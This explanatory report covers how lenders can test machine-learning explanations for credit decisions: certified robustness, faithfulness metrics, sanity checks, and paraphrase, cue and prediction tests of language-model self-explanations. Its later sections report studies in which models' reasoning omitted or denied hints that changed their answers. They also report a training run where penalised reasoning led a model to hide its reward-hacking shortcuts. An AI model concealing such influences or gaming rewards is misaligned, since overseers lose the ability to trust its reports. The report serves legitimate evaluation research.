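Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence takes 150 sets. Estimating it to within 1 percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this statistical guarantee may not be enough where the stakes are high. Even when the rate is 95%, an adversary could search for the remaining 5% of combinations.

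A lender may not need either method. If a model has 17 columns and the letter lists four, there are only 8,192 combinations of the other 13 to reveal. A computer can try them all and get an exact answer for the original model.

Even an exact answer doesn't show whether the explanation is robust. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 36%, and the tester hides a score by setting it to zero. Applicant A's risk is 51% with debt alone, 50% with missed payments alone, and 51% with both. A is refused in all three cases, so "debt" and "missed payments" both pass as stable explanations. The lender could give A one reason and B the other, and have a valid certificate for each explanation.

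Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel's importance in an explanation. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, explain each one, and record whether each pixel is among the most important, for example in the top half. If a pixel gets the same result in clearly more than 75% of the copies, the method guarantees that result under any change to the image up to a certain total size. Otherwise it abstains for that pixel. This maximum size is the noise level multiplied by a number that depends on the 75% threshold, here 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10.

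With noise of 0.1, the same method would sensibly abstain from naming a main reason for either applicant. For A, debt has the larger gradient in only 53% of the copies. The method would name debt only for someone whose debt score exceeded their missed-payment score by about 0.1 or more. A lender could respond to an abstention by listing both reasons without ranking them.

| Certificate | What stays the same | Which changes it covers | Confidence | Cost per case |
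|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | The smoothed model's prediction | Revealing any r more features | Certain | 64 runs of the model, and some accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | The original model's prediction, at an estimated rate | Revealing up to r random features | 90%, to within 10 points | 150 runs of the model |
| Anani and colleagues | Whether each pixel counts as important | Any change to the image with a total size up to 0.10 | 99.9% | 100 runs of the explainer |

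The radius of 0.10 is the straight-line distance over the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows an average change of less than a tenth of one brightness level. Ghorbani and colleagues searched changes about 120 times as large, on the usual scales. Even at this small radius, Anani and colleagues could certify almost no pixels for most gradient-based methods applied to the input image. Among all methods applied to the input image, the most robust was RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

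A high certification rate can also be meaningless. When Anani and colleagues applied the plain gradient method to the network's last layer of image-like values, it got one of the highest rates because it produced nearly the same grid pattern every time. In a test with four pictures side by side, the method pointed to the correct one no better than chance.

For a lender, the main drawback of this kind of certificate is that the explainer has to run 100 times. Hwang and colleagues needed ten seconds per SHAP explanation, and at that speed each applicant would take about 17 minutes. That is practical for a sample of audited cases but probably not for every letter.

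Researchers have begun to extend these guarantees to explanations of a model's internal parts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies random smoothing to the search for a circuit, the set of parts responsible for a behaviour. The method repeats the search on altered versions of the example dataset, and guarantees that the decision to include or exclude a part won't change under a limited number of edits to those examples. This would help an engineer whose circuit diagram might otherwise depend on a few unusual examples, but the guarantee doesn't cover a change in the random seed used to train a sparse autoencoder.

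### When the lender supplies the explanations

A model's owner can manipulate explanations to mislead an auditor, and Sarpong and Commey call the adversarial manipulation of attributions well documented. Certifying that an explanation is robust does not protect against this, because a misleading explanation can also be robust.

An outside auditor therefore needs more than the explanations. The auditor should at least be able to submit applications of their choice and see the scores. They can change one fact at a time, such as the applicant's age, and see whether the score changes, without relying on any explainer. This won't reveal discrimination that works through a related feature such as the postcode, so the auditor also needs the lender's records of decisions and repayments to compare how the model treats different groups. The auditor can also use these records to check that the model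 under test gives the same scores that real applicants received. With access to the model itself, the auditor can run an explainer with settings that the lender didn't choose.

The lender may object that its model is a trade secret. Giving the auditor confidential access would address much of that objection. Similarly, the EU court's Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company to show disputed information to a regulator or court. An auditor who receives only the explanations can judge whether they are clear and consistent, but has no basis for approving the model.

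## Checking that a stable explanation is also faithful

If a lender's refusal letters always gave missed payments as the reason, these explanations would pass every stability and robustness test but contain no information about the model. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation like this is optimal if low sensitivity is the only goal. The lender therefore also has to compare its explanations with what the model does.

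### Removing a feature

The most direct test is to replace a feature named in the explanation with a neutral value, rerun the model, and record how far the score falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two versions. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the named features, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester removes everything else, so a low value is good.

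Applicant A has 0.51 for debt and 0.50 for missed payments, and the gradient gave debt all the weight. Setting debt to zero lowers the risk only from 0.51 to 0.50, because missed payments then determine it. If a letter gives debt as the only reason, that explanation has a perfect sufficiency score of zero but a very poor comprehensiveness score of 0.01.

The gradient is still correct, but it is the answer to a different question.

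| Explainer | Question | Answer for A (debt, missed payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply does the risk change if this score changes slightly? | 1, 0 |
| Removal | How much lower would the risk be without this score? | 0.01, 0 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | What is this score's share of the total risk of 0.51? | 0.26, 0.25 |

Removing one feature at a time is misleading when either of two features would be enough to cause a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues note that neither feature then gets any credit. Removing both scores together lowers A's risk by the full 0.51, so the tester should also remove features in groups.

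The neutral value can also mislead because, like random noise, it can produce an unrealistic application, and the score may then change because the input is strange. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this problem when testing explanations of models that read documents such as forms and receipts. They replaced between 10% and 80% of each document with various neutral values and kept the values that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that all the values remove information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from unrealistic input. But a value may also reduce performance less because it leaves some of the information in place.

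Removal tests also favour explainers that work by removal. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explainers and found that Occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time, was the most faithful overall. They used the same replacement values to produce the explanations and to test them, which probably helped Occlusion.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and explained the same image after each step. In a second test, they compared explanations of networks trained on shuffled labels with explanations of normally trained networks.

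Plain gradients changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture even when all the weights were random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such a method can't help debug a model, however sensible its pictures look.

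For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the explanations were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised, but the rank correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero when the comparison included their plus and minus signs. A lender running this test should therefore keep the signs.

A method that fails a sanity check on one task may pass it on another. Guided Backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results can also depend on how the tester randomises the weights. Passing is weak evidence too, because an explainer that output random numbers would pass.

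Models made of decision trees have no weights to randomise, but the lender can shuffle the repayment outcomes in the training data, retrain the model, and explain the same applications again. The letter that always cites missed payments would fail this test because it would stay the same even though the model had changed.

### Measuring infidelity

Yeh and colleagues use an attribution to predict how the score will respond to a change, and measure the error:

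$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here x is the application, f is the model's score, φ is the list of attributions, and I is the amount the tester subtracts from each feature. Multiplying each amount by that feature's attribution and adding up the results gives the predicted fall in the score. The formula subtracts the actual fall, squares the difference, and averages over many changes. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

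Suppose the tester removes A's debt, then A's missed payments, then both. The gradient predicts falls of 0.51, 0 and 0.51, while the actual falls are 0.01, 0 and 0.51. The only error is 0.50, so the infidelity is 0.50² / 3, or 0.083. If the tester instead changes each score by 0.005, the gradient predicts every fall exactly, so its infidelity is zero.

Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known explainers each minimize infidelity for some kind of change to the input. The gradient is best for tiny changes, removal is best for removing one feature, and Shapley values are best for removing groups of features when the groups are weighted in a particular way. The choice of changes therefore strongly affects which explainer scores best.

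In a small experiment, 16 people saw explanations of networks that relied either on a photograph or on the caption beside it. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, people identified which half the network relied on 88% of the time. With three standard explanations, they were right 47% to 53% of the time, about as good as guessing. The explanation that minimised infidelity had an advantage because it was based on input changes that removed exactly one half or the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence for matching the test to the question than for using infidelity in general.

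### When smoothing makes an explanation more faithful

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an application makes the explanation more stable but can make it less faithful, which infidelity can measure. The table uses the same three removals for A and a new applicant, D, who has 0.90 for debt and 0.10 for missed payments.

| Explanation | Maximum sensitivity for A (radius 0.01) | Infidelity for A | Infidelity for D |
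|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.41 | 0.083 | 0.003 |
| Averaged over noise of 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| Averaged over noise of 1 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 0 | 0.041 | 0.095 |

A little smoothing improves A's explanation on both measures and leaves D's unchanged. More noise improves stability further but makes D's explanation less faithful, because it gives weight to missed payments, which hardly matter for D. Unlimited smoothing would give everyone equal weights. This constant explanation beats the plain gradient for A, so a tester who checked only applicants like A would miss the loss of faithfulness for D.

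Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern on images of handwritten digits. Smoothing reduced the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As they widened the noise, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity eventually rose. They proved that smoothing reduces infidelity when the explanation varies much more than the model does between nearby inputs and the errors in neighbouring explanations partly cancel out.

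Even mild smoothing can make an explanation less faithful for tiny changes. If A's debt falls by 0.005, the risk also falls by 0.005, but the gradient averaged over noise of 0.1 predicts only about half that drop.

### What an attribution cannot tell

With any attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive attribution is not a reliable sign that reducing the feature would lower the score, though people often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline average. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

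Suppose a model has only one feature, the applicant's risk is 50%, and the average is 22%. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to be +28 points, whether the risk rises or falls as the feature increases near the applicant's value. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether raising or lowering the feature would reduce the risk.

Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features, provided that the features are continuous and the family of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone uses a rule to decide from an attribution whether the score rises or falls with a feature. The rule's worst-case success rates for rising and falling models can't add up to more than 100%, which is the total for a coin toss.

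This is a worst-case result, so real models could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and tested whether attributions showed the effect of moderate changes to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images, and there was no way to know in advance when they would work.

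The recommended check is to query the model directly. Under the assumptions behind this recommendation, checking whether a network responds to any of ten features could take about 20,000 runs, but testing one specific piece of advice takes one. A refusal letter should not give advice based on an attribution unless the model has been run to test that advice.

Stability can also lead to bad advice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions which change gradually with the input can point applicants in the wrong direction near the decision boundary, where the right direction may change abruptly.

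### How well the measures agree

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different explanation. The model has four features and a score of 20, and removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An attribution with those numbers has zero infidelity. But because the features interact, its top two are not the best pair on the other two measures. For sufficiency, keeping only the top two lowers the score by 19, while keeping a different pair lowers it by 13. For comprehensiveness, removing the top two lowers the score by 14, while removing the other two lowers it by 19.

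Results on real models are mixed. Saifullah and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement among several removal-based measures but judged two others unsuitable for their models. Infidelity scored most explainers nearly the same, and monotonicity was almost always zero.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each explanation and tests it on new data. The resulting rankings of four explainers correlated only moderately with those from infidelity (0.43) and from faithfulness correlation (0.45), which compares attributions with the effects of removing random groups of features. On three credit datasets, *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) found correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 between a faithfulness measure and a rank-based version of it, so even changing a measure's formula can alter some results.

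Explanations can also differ and still have similar faithfulness scores. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), two explainers ranked database columns differently but had almost the same scores.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where the results differ. That is sensible for comparing explainers, but it doesn't help a lender decide which result to rely on. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims, so the choice of measure should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

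### Short letters and convincing letters

A short refusal notice can leave out the reason that would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues give an example based on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for US refusal notices. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values assign 2 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

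The lender could list more reasons or put the full attribution in an appendix. Under official guidance on the US rules, a notice may not leave out any principal reason, so a fixed limit on length is risky.

When a faithful explanation seems implausible, the developer should investigate the model rather than rewrite the explanation. For example, if a model wrongly treats a high income as a risk, a faithful letter will include a reason that looks absurd. Rewriting the letter would make it more convincing but hide the fault. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that people can be satisfied with an explanation and believe it helped them understand the system, yet still answer questions about the system incorrectly. The lender therefore shouldn't let high satisfaction ratings make up for a failed faithfulness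 test.

### An order of tests for the lender

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that developers should assess faithfulness first, because they can do so without users and because it helps them identify other problems. A quick check for noise in the explainer should come even earlier, since noise would distort the results of every other test.

1. Explain the same applications several times. If the reasons change, increase the number of samples before continuing.
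2. Shuffle the repayment outcomes, retrain the model and explain the applications again. If the explanations stay the same, reject the explainer.
3. Check the reasons in individual letters against the original model, using the rule below.
4. Compare similar applicants whose scores barely differ. If their reasons differ, look for a switch in the model before smoothing the explanation.
5. Search for worst-case changes if anyone has a motive to manipulate the explanations.
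6. Test the surviving explanations with loan officers and applicants.

In the third step, the tester replaces every feature named in the letter with its value for an applicant who only just qualified, recalculates any ratios, and reruns the model. If the model still refuses the loan, the lender should reject the letter. Using an applicant who just qualified keeps the values realistic and fits Shanklin and colleagues' argument that a refusal notice should compare the applicant with the standard for approval.

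A letter that listed every feature would pass this test, so the tester then restores the named features one at a time. If the model still approves the loan with one restored, the lender should drop that reason or present it as an alternative.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.36 and the applicant who just qualified has 0.35 on both scores. If A's letter names only debt, we change A's debt score to 0.35. The risk falls to 0.50, which is still too high for A to qualify, so the letter fails the check. A letter that names only missed payments also fails, because changing that score alone leaves the risk at 0.51. Both letters could still be certified as stable. A letter that names both reasons passes, because changing both scores lowers the risk to 0.35. Restoring either score would mean A is refused again, so both reasons belong in the letter.

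If a letter fails, the lender can search for reasons that pass. A model with 17 features has only 833 possible sets of one, two or three features, so a computer can try them all.

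## Testing explanations that language models write

A lender could have a language model read each application, recommend a decision and write the reasons. A tester can't compare these texts by subtracting one from another, as with lists of attributions, because two texts with hardly any words in common may give the same reason, and two that differ by a single "not" may give opposite ones. A fluent text can also be unfaithful, like the rationale for the venture applicant.

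That rationale described another model's attributions, so the tester could check it against them. A self-explanation, in which a model explains its own answer, is harder to check because it comes with no list of attributions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. The tester therefore has to change the question and see what happens to the answer and the stated reasons.

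### Reasons written before the answer and after it

A language model produces text piece by piece, and the text so far affects what comes next. Written reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it comes first. A justification written afterwards is at best an accurate reconstruction of how the model reached the answer.

A model may write its reasoning before its answer without the reasoning influencing the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut off models' reasoning partway and asked for the answer. If it was the same as with the full reasoning, they concluded that the model had probably already reached it. In one family of models, reasoning mattered more as the models grew to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and less beyond that size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what this test measures. A strong model may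 be able to answer an easy question correctly without any reasoning, and would then look unfaithful merely because it is good at the task.

Another test is to plant an error in the model's reasoning and check whether the rest of the text builds on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and finds that the influence of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. A lender should therefore include borderline applications in the test, because the model may refuse a hopeless one whatever reasoning it has written.

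*RFEval* (2026) gave models reasoning that argued for a wrong answer, and counted a model as faithful if its answer followed from that reasoning. Accuracy and faithfulness had no detectable relationship after the analysis controlled for differences between models and tasks. So a model's accuracy in predicting defaults doesn't show whether its written reasoning produced the predictions.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking models for an explanation made them less accurate, so the lender should measure accuracy with the prompt it will use on real applicants.

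### Asking the same question in other words

In a paraphrase test, the tester asks for the same decision in several wordings and compares the reasons. Suppose a model refuses the venture applicant all three times:

| Question | Reasons in the text | Features named |
|---|---|---|
| Should the bank approve this loan? | The amount is too high and the applicant rents. | Loan size, renting |
| Would you lend to this person? | They want to borrow a full year's income and own no property. | Loan size, renting |
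| Is this application too risky? | New ventures often fail, and it is a large sum. | Venture purpose, loan size |

The first two texts look different but list the same features, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. Each has a similarity of 0.33 with the third, so the average over the three pairs is 0.56. The tester should also record whether each text describes a feature as raising or lowering the risk, since the rationale in the lending study got this wrong.

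*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) ran a test of this kind on models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models ranked the records' fields by importance under different prompts. ChatGPT-5's rankings were the most consistent, but their average rank correlation was only about 0.6 on Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of items keep their order. Without ties, 0.6 means that a fifth of the pairs change order. For a loan model with 17 features, that would be about 27 of the 136 pairs.

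Rewording a question can change the model's answer as well as its reasons. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), up to 47% of the sets of paraphrased questions contained conflicting answers, even with random word choice turned off. The tester should compare reasons only where the decisions match and report conflicting decisions separately. Conflicting decisions are more serious because they mean an applicant's loan can depend on how the officer phrases a question. As with other explainers, the tester should start by repeating the same question word for word.

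A consistency score means little unless the tester also reports how much the wording changed, because replacing one word is an easier test than rewriting the question. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) had a language model rate the strength of each change so that they could compare models under changes of equal strength. Changes to the question generally affected models more than changes to their chain of thought. They conclude that comparisons are fair only within one type of change.

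Framing can change what a model reports about itself even when its functional state stays the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had four models rate how aversive their situation was, and gave them a tool called "reset_state" that altered the framing but not the functional state. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 after it used the tool, and the other three models' ratings also fell. These ratings describe a state rather than give reasons for a decision, so the result applies only loosely to loan letters.

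As with other stability tests, passing this one is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. If general expectations about credit shape the text, as Pratama and Tseng suspected in the venture applicant's case, the same wrong reason will tend to appear in every wording.

### Adding a cue that should not matter

A cue test looks for reasons that an explanation leaves out. The tester adds an irrelevant remark to the application, such as that the branch manager expects a refusal, and asks the model for a decision with and without it. The tester then counts how often the explanation mentions the remark in cases where it changed the decision.

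Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 used cues such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025 Anthropic ran a larger test on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering, by inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models have denied seeing a hint that they used.

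Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with published parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The average was 53.9% when the hint was an answer suggested by the user, which is the closest match to an officer who types "I'd turn this one down" before asking for a recommendation.

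In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then systematically suppress it. Suppression may not fully explain the gap, because a keyword search is crude and a short answer has less room for such details. Whatever the cause, an officer who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. The lender should store the chain of thought and test both it and the final answer.

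How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A supplier that chose its own hints could therefore get almost any score it wanted.

Scores also depend on how cases are classified. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints suggested by the user, the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Random changes of answer also distort the score. Suppose the manager's remark is followed by 50 new refusals among 1,000 applications, but asking again without the remark also produces 20 new refusals. Only about 30 of the 50 are due to the remark. If the model mentions the remark in exactly those 30, it scores 60% even though it disclosed the remark's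 influence every time. With just 50 cases, the score also has a sampling error of about 14 percentage points either way.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. The manager's remark might lead the model to give more weight to the applicant's debt, and an explanation that cites the debt but not the remark would then be incomplete but not false. This is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but the applicant would still want to know about the remark.

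A model could also score 100% by mentioning every remark in the file, without showing which ones mattered. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledge cues more often than other models. It lists further limits of its test, including that it covers one artificial cue at a time, while a real decision may have many causes.

Some of a hint's influence on a model may be settled before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input. Before the chain of thought began, the probes could predict whether the model would use a hint, about as accurately as a language model that had read the whole chain. A tester with access to the model's internals could use a probe to find cases of hint use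 that the text doesn't show.

Cue tests also become less informative as models improve, because cues change stronger models' answers less often. If a cue changes almost no answers, the tester has almost no explanations to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

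### Predicting the model's other answers

A prediction test checks whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers, and it needs no misleading cue. If a model answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim", a reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has given the reader a false idea of how the model behaves, even though both answers are correct. The example comes from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). The test goes back to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which called for explanations general enough to cover new questions and precise enough to lead to correct predictions.

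Many answers are easy to guess without an explanation, so Mayne and colleagues also measured how well a predictor did without one. Their score, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Each A is the fraction of correct predictions, with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%. A negative score means the explanation misleads.

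The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a question and explained its answer, and five other language models then predicted its answer to a related question. In most datasets, the related question used a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Across 7,000 such pairs, every model's explanations improved the predictions on average, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. The result was similar when the predictors received the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users.

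This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain real information, but a further experiment limits how much of that information can be attributed to self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the replacement explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The remaining advantage of self-explanations was consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as a sign that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. But the predictors could have learned most of what they did from any capable model's explanation of why someone might give that answer.

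Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related question wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely than usual, but changing their sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting their reasoning into words and were not hiding social bias. None of the datasets concerned lending decisions, so a lender would still have to check whether this holds for its own applications.

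A poor choice of related questions can undermine the test. If a question is too distant from the original, a reader can't predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model would also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. Questions that change only one feature are too close to the original to show how features combine.

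This test is even harder to apply to free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* notes that a reader may be able to predict that a news summary will mention the opening ceremony of the Olympics, but not how it will be worded. Loan decisions suit the test better because they have only a few possible answers. Suppose the letter to the venture applicant says that the bank won't lend more than half a year's income. A reader would predict approval for $40,000 on a salary of $92,000, and the lender can submit that application to check the prediction.

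Language models are convenient predictors, but applicants have to understand the letter, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran its prediction test with people as well as language models.

Explanations that close a third of the gap overall may still be useless for one kind of applicant, and Mayne and colleagues warn that their score offers no worst-case guarantee. The lender should report results separately for groups such as the self-employed and read each misleading explanation.

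### Training explanations to look good

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model for writing things they dislike. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The case involved reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. The affected model came from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the results are not for Gemini 4 Argon itself.

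According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

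The two percentages understate the change if shortcuts also became more common. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked progress by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and thought the training had succeeded.

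In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the mechanism is simple enough to worry a lender. If the lender's staff mark down every explanation that mentions the applicant's postcode, the model can earn better marks by not using the postcode or by using it without mentioning it, and the marks would be the same either way.

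A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer when training does not reward or penalize the reasoning itself. In the 2025 Anthropic study, models rewarded only for their final answers learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards agreement between what a model writes about its behaviour and what it does, which is harder to fake. The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as one that involves discrimination, and separately responds to an actual request of that type. It produces each output without seeing the other, and training rewards the pair if the behaviour fits the description. A lender could ask the model how it treats applicants who rent, and then check the answer by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in home ownership.

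Training can improve the agreement between a model's description and its behaviour by making the description more accurate or by changing the behaviour to fit it. If the behaviour changes, the lender has a new lending policy and has to check its accuracy and fairness again before using it. The lender should also keep some types of question out of the training, so that it can test whether the descriptions are accurate on subjects for which the model was never rewarded.

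## Letting users question explanations and correct the model

An interactive explanation lets people ask questions that even a faithful refusal letter may leave unanswered. The venture applicant, for example, could ask whether the bank would have approved a smaller loan.

Interactive systems differ in what the user can change. On a dashboard, the user changes the view, for example by switching from an attribution chart to a counterfactual. Other systems let the user change the question, and they compute a new explanation to answer it. In a dialogue, the user can also build on earlier questions, as in "and what if they owned a home?" A few systems let the user change the model by marking a reason as wrong.

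Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue that users should be able to adjust the content of an explanation, not only how they view it. An interactive dashboard lets users change the view but not the content of each explanation.

### Asking why, and why despite

Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a voice assistant that answers questions about loan decisions made by a decision tree trained on the German credit data. Answering 13 questions aloud took people too long, so they instead chose one of ten fictional applicants by scanning a printed card, and could then change that applicant's details by voice.

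Glass-Box answers every "why" question with a counterfactual. It searches the tree's end points, called leaves, for one that gives the opposite decision with the fewest changes to the applicant's data. The user can restrict which features the answer may change. The table uses invented answers to show how this could work for the venture applicant.

| Question | Restriction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
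| Why? | None | The bank would have approved a loan of $40,000 or less. |
| Why, despite the loan size? | Leave out the loan size | The bank would have approved the loan for an income of $210,000 or more. |
| Why, given home ownership? | Include home ownership | The bank would have approved $55,000 or less for a homeowner. |
| What if I asked for $50,000? | The user chooses the change | The bank would still have refused. |

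An applicant who repeats a "why" question to Glass-Box gets longer and longer counterfactuals until none are left. The applicant can also ask "Is the decision fair?", and Glass-Box searches for a counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic such as age or gender. If it finds one, it reports unfair treatment, though this check detects only direct discrimination.

Sokol and Flach used this work to draw up requirements for interactive explanations. The system should tell users what they can adjust and where the limits are. Its answers should be short, avoid repeating what the user already knows, and make clear when the context has changed. Users should be able to undo their actions, and the system should warn them if the same question could get a different answer later. It should also state whether an answer applies to anyone else, because people tended to assume that one person's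 explanation held for similar people.

Six experts and 11 visitors to a research festival gave informal feedback on Glass-Box. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said the adjusted ones gave them information the default one had not. Their most common worry was that they could not argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. Sokol and Flach approached only people who showed an interest, and they did not measure what anyone understood.

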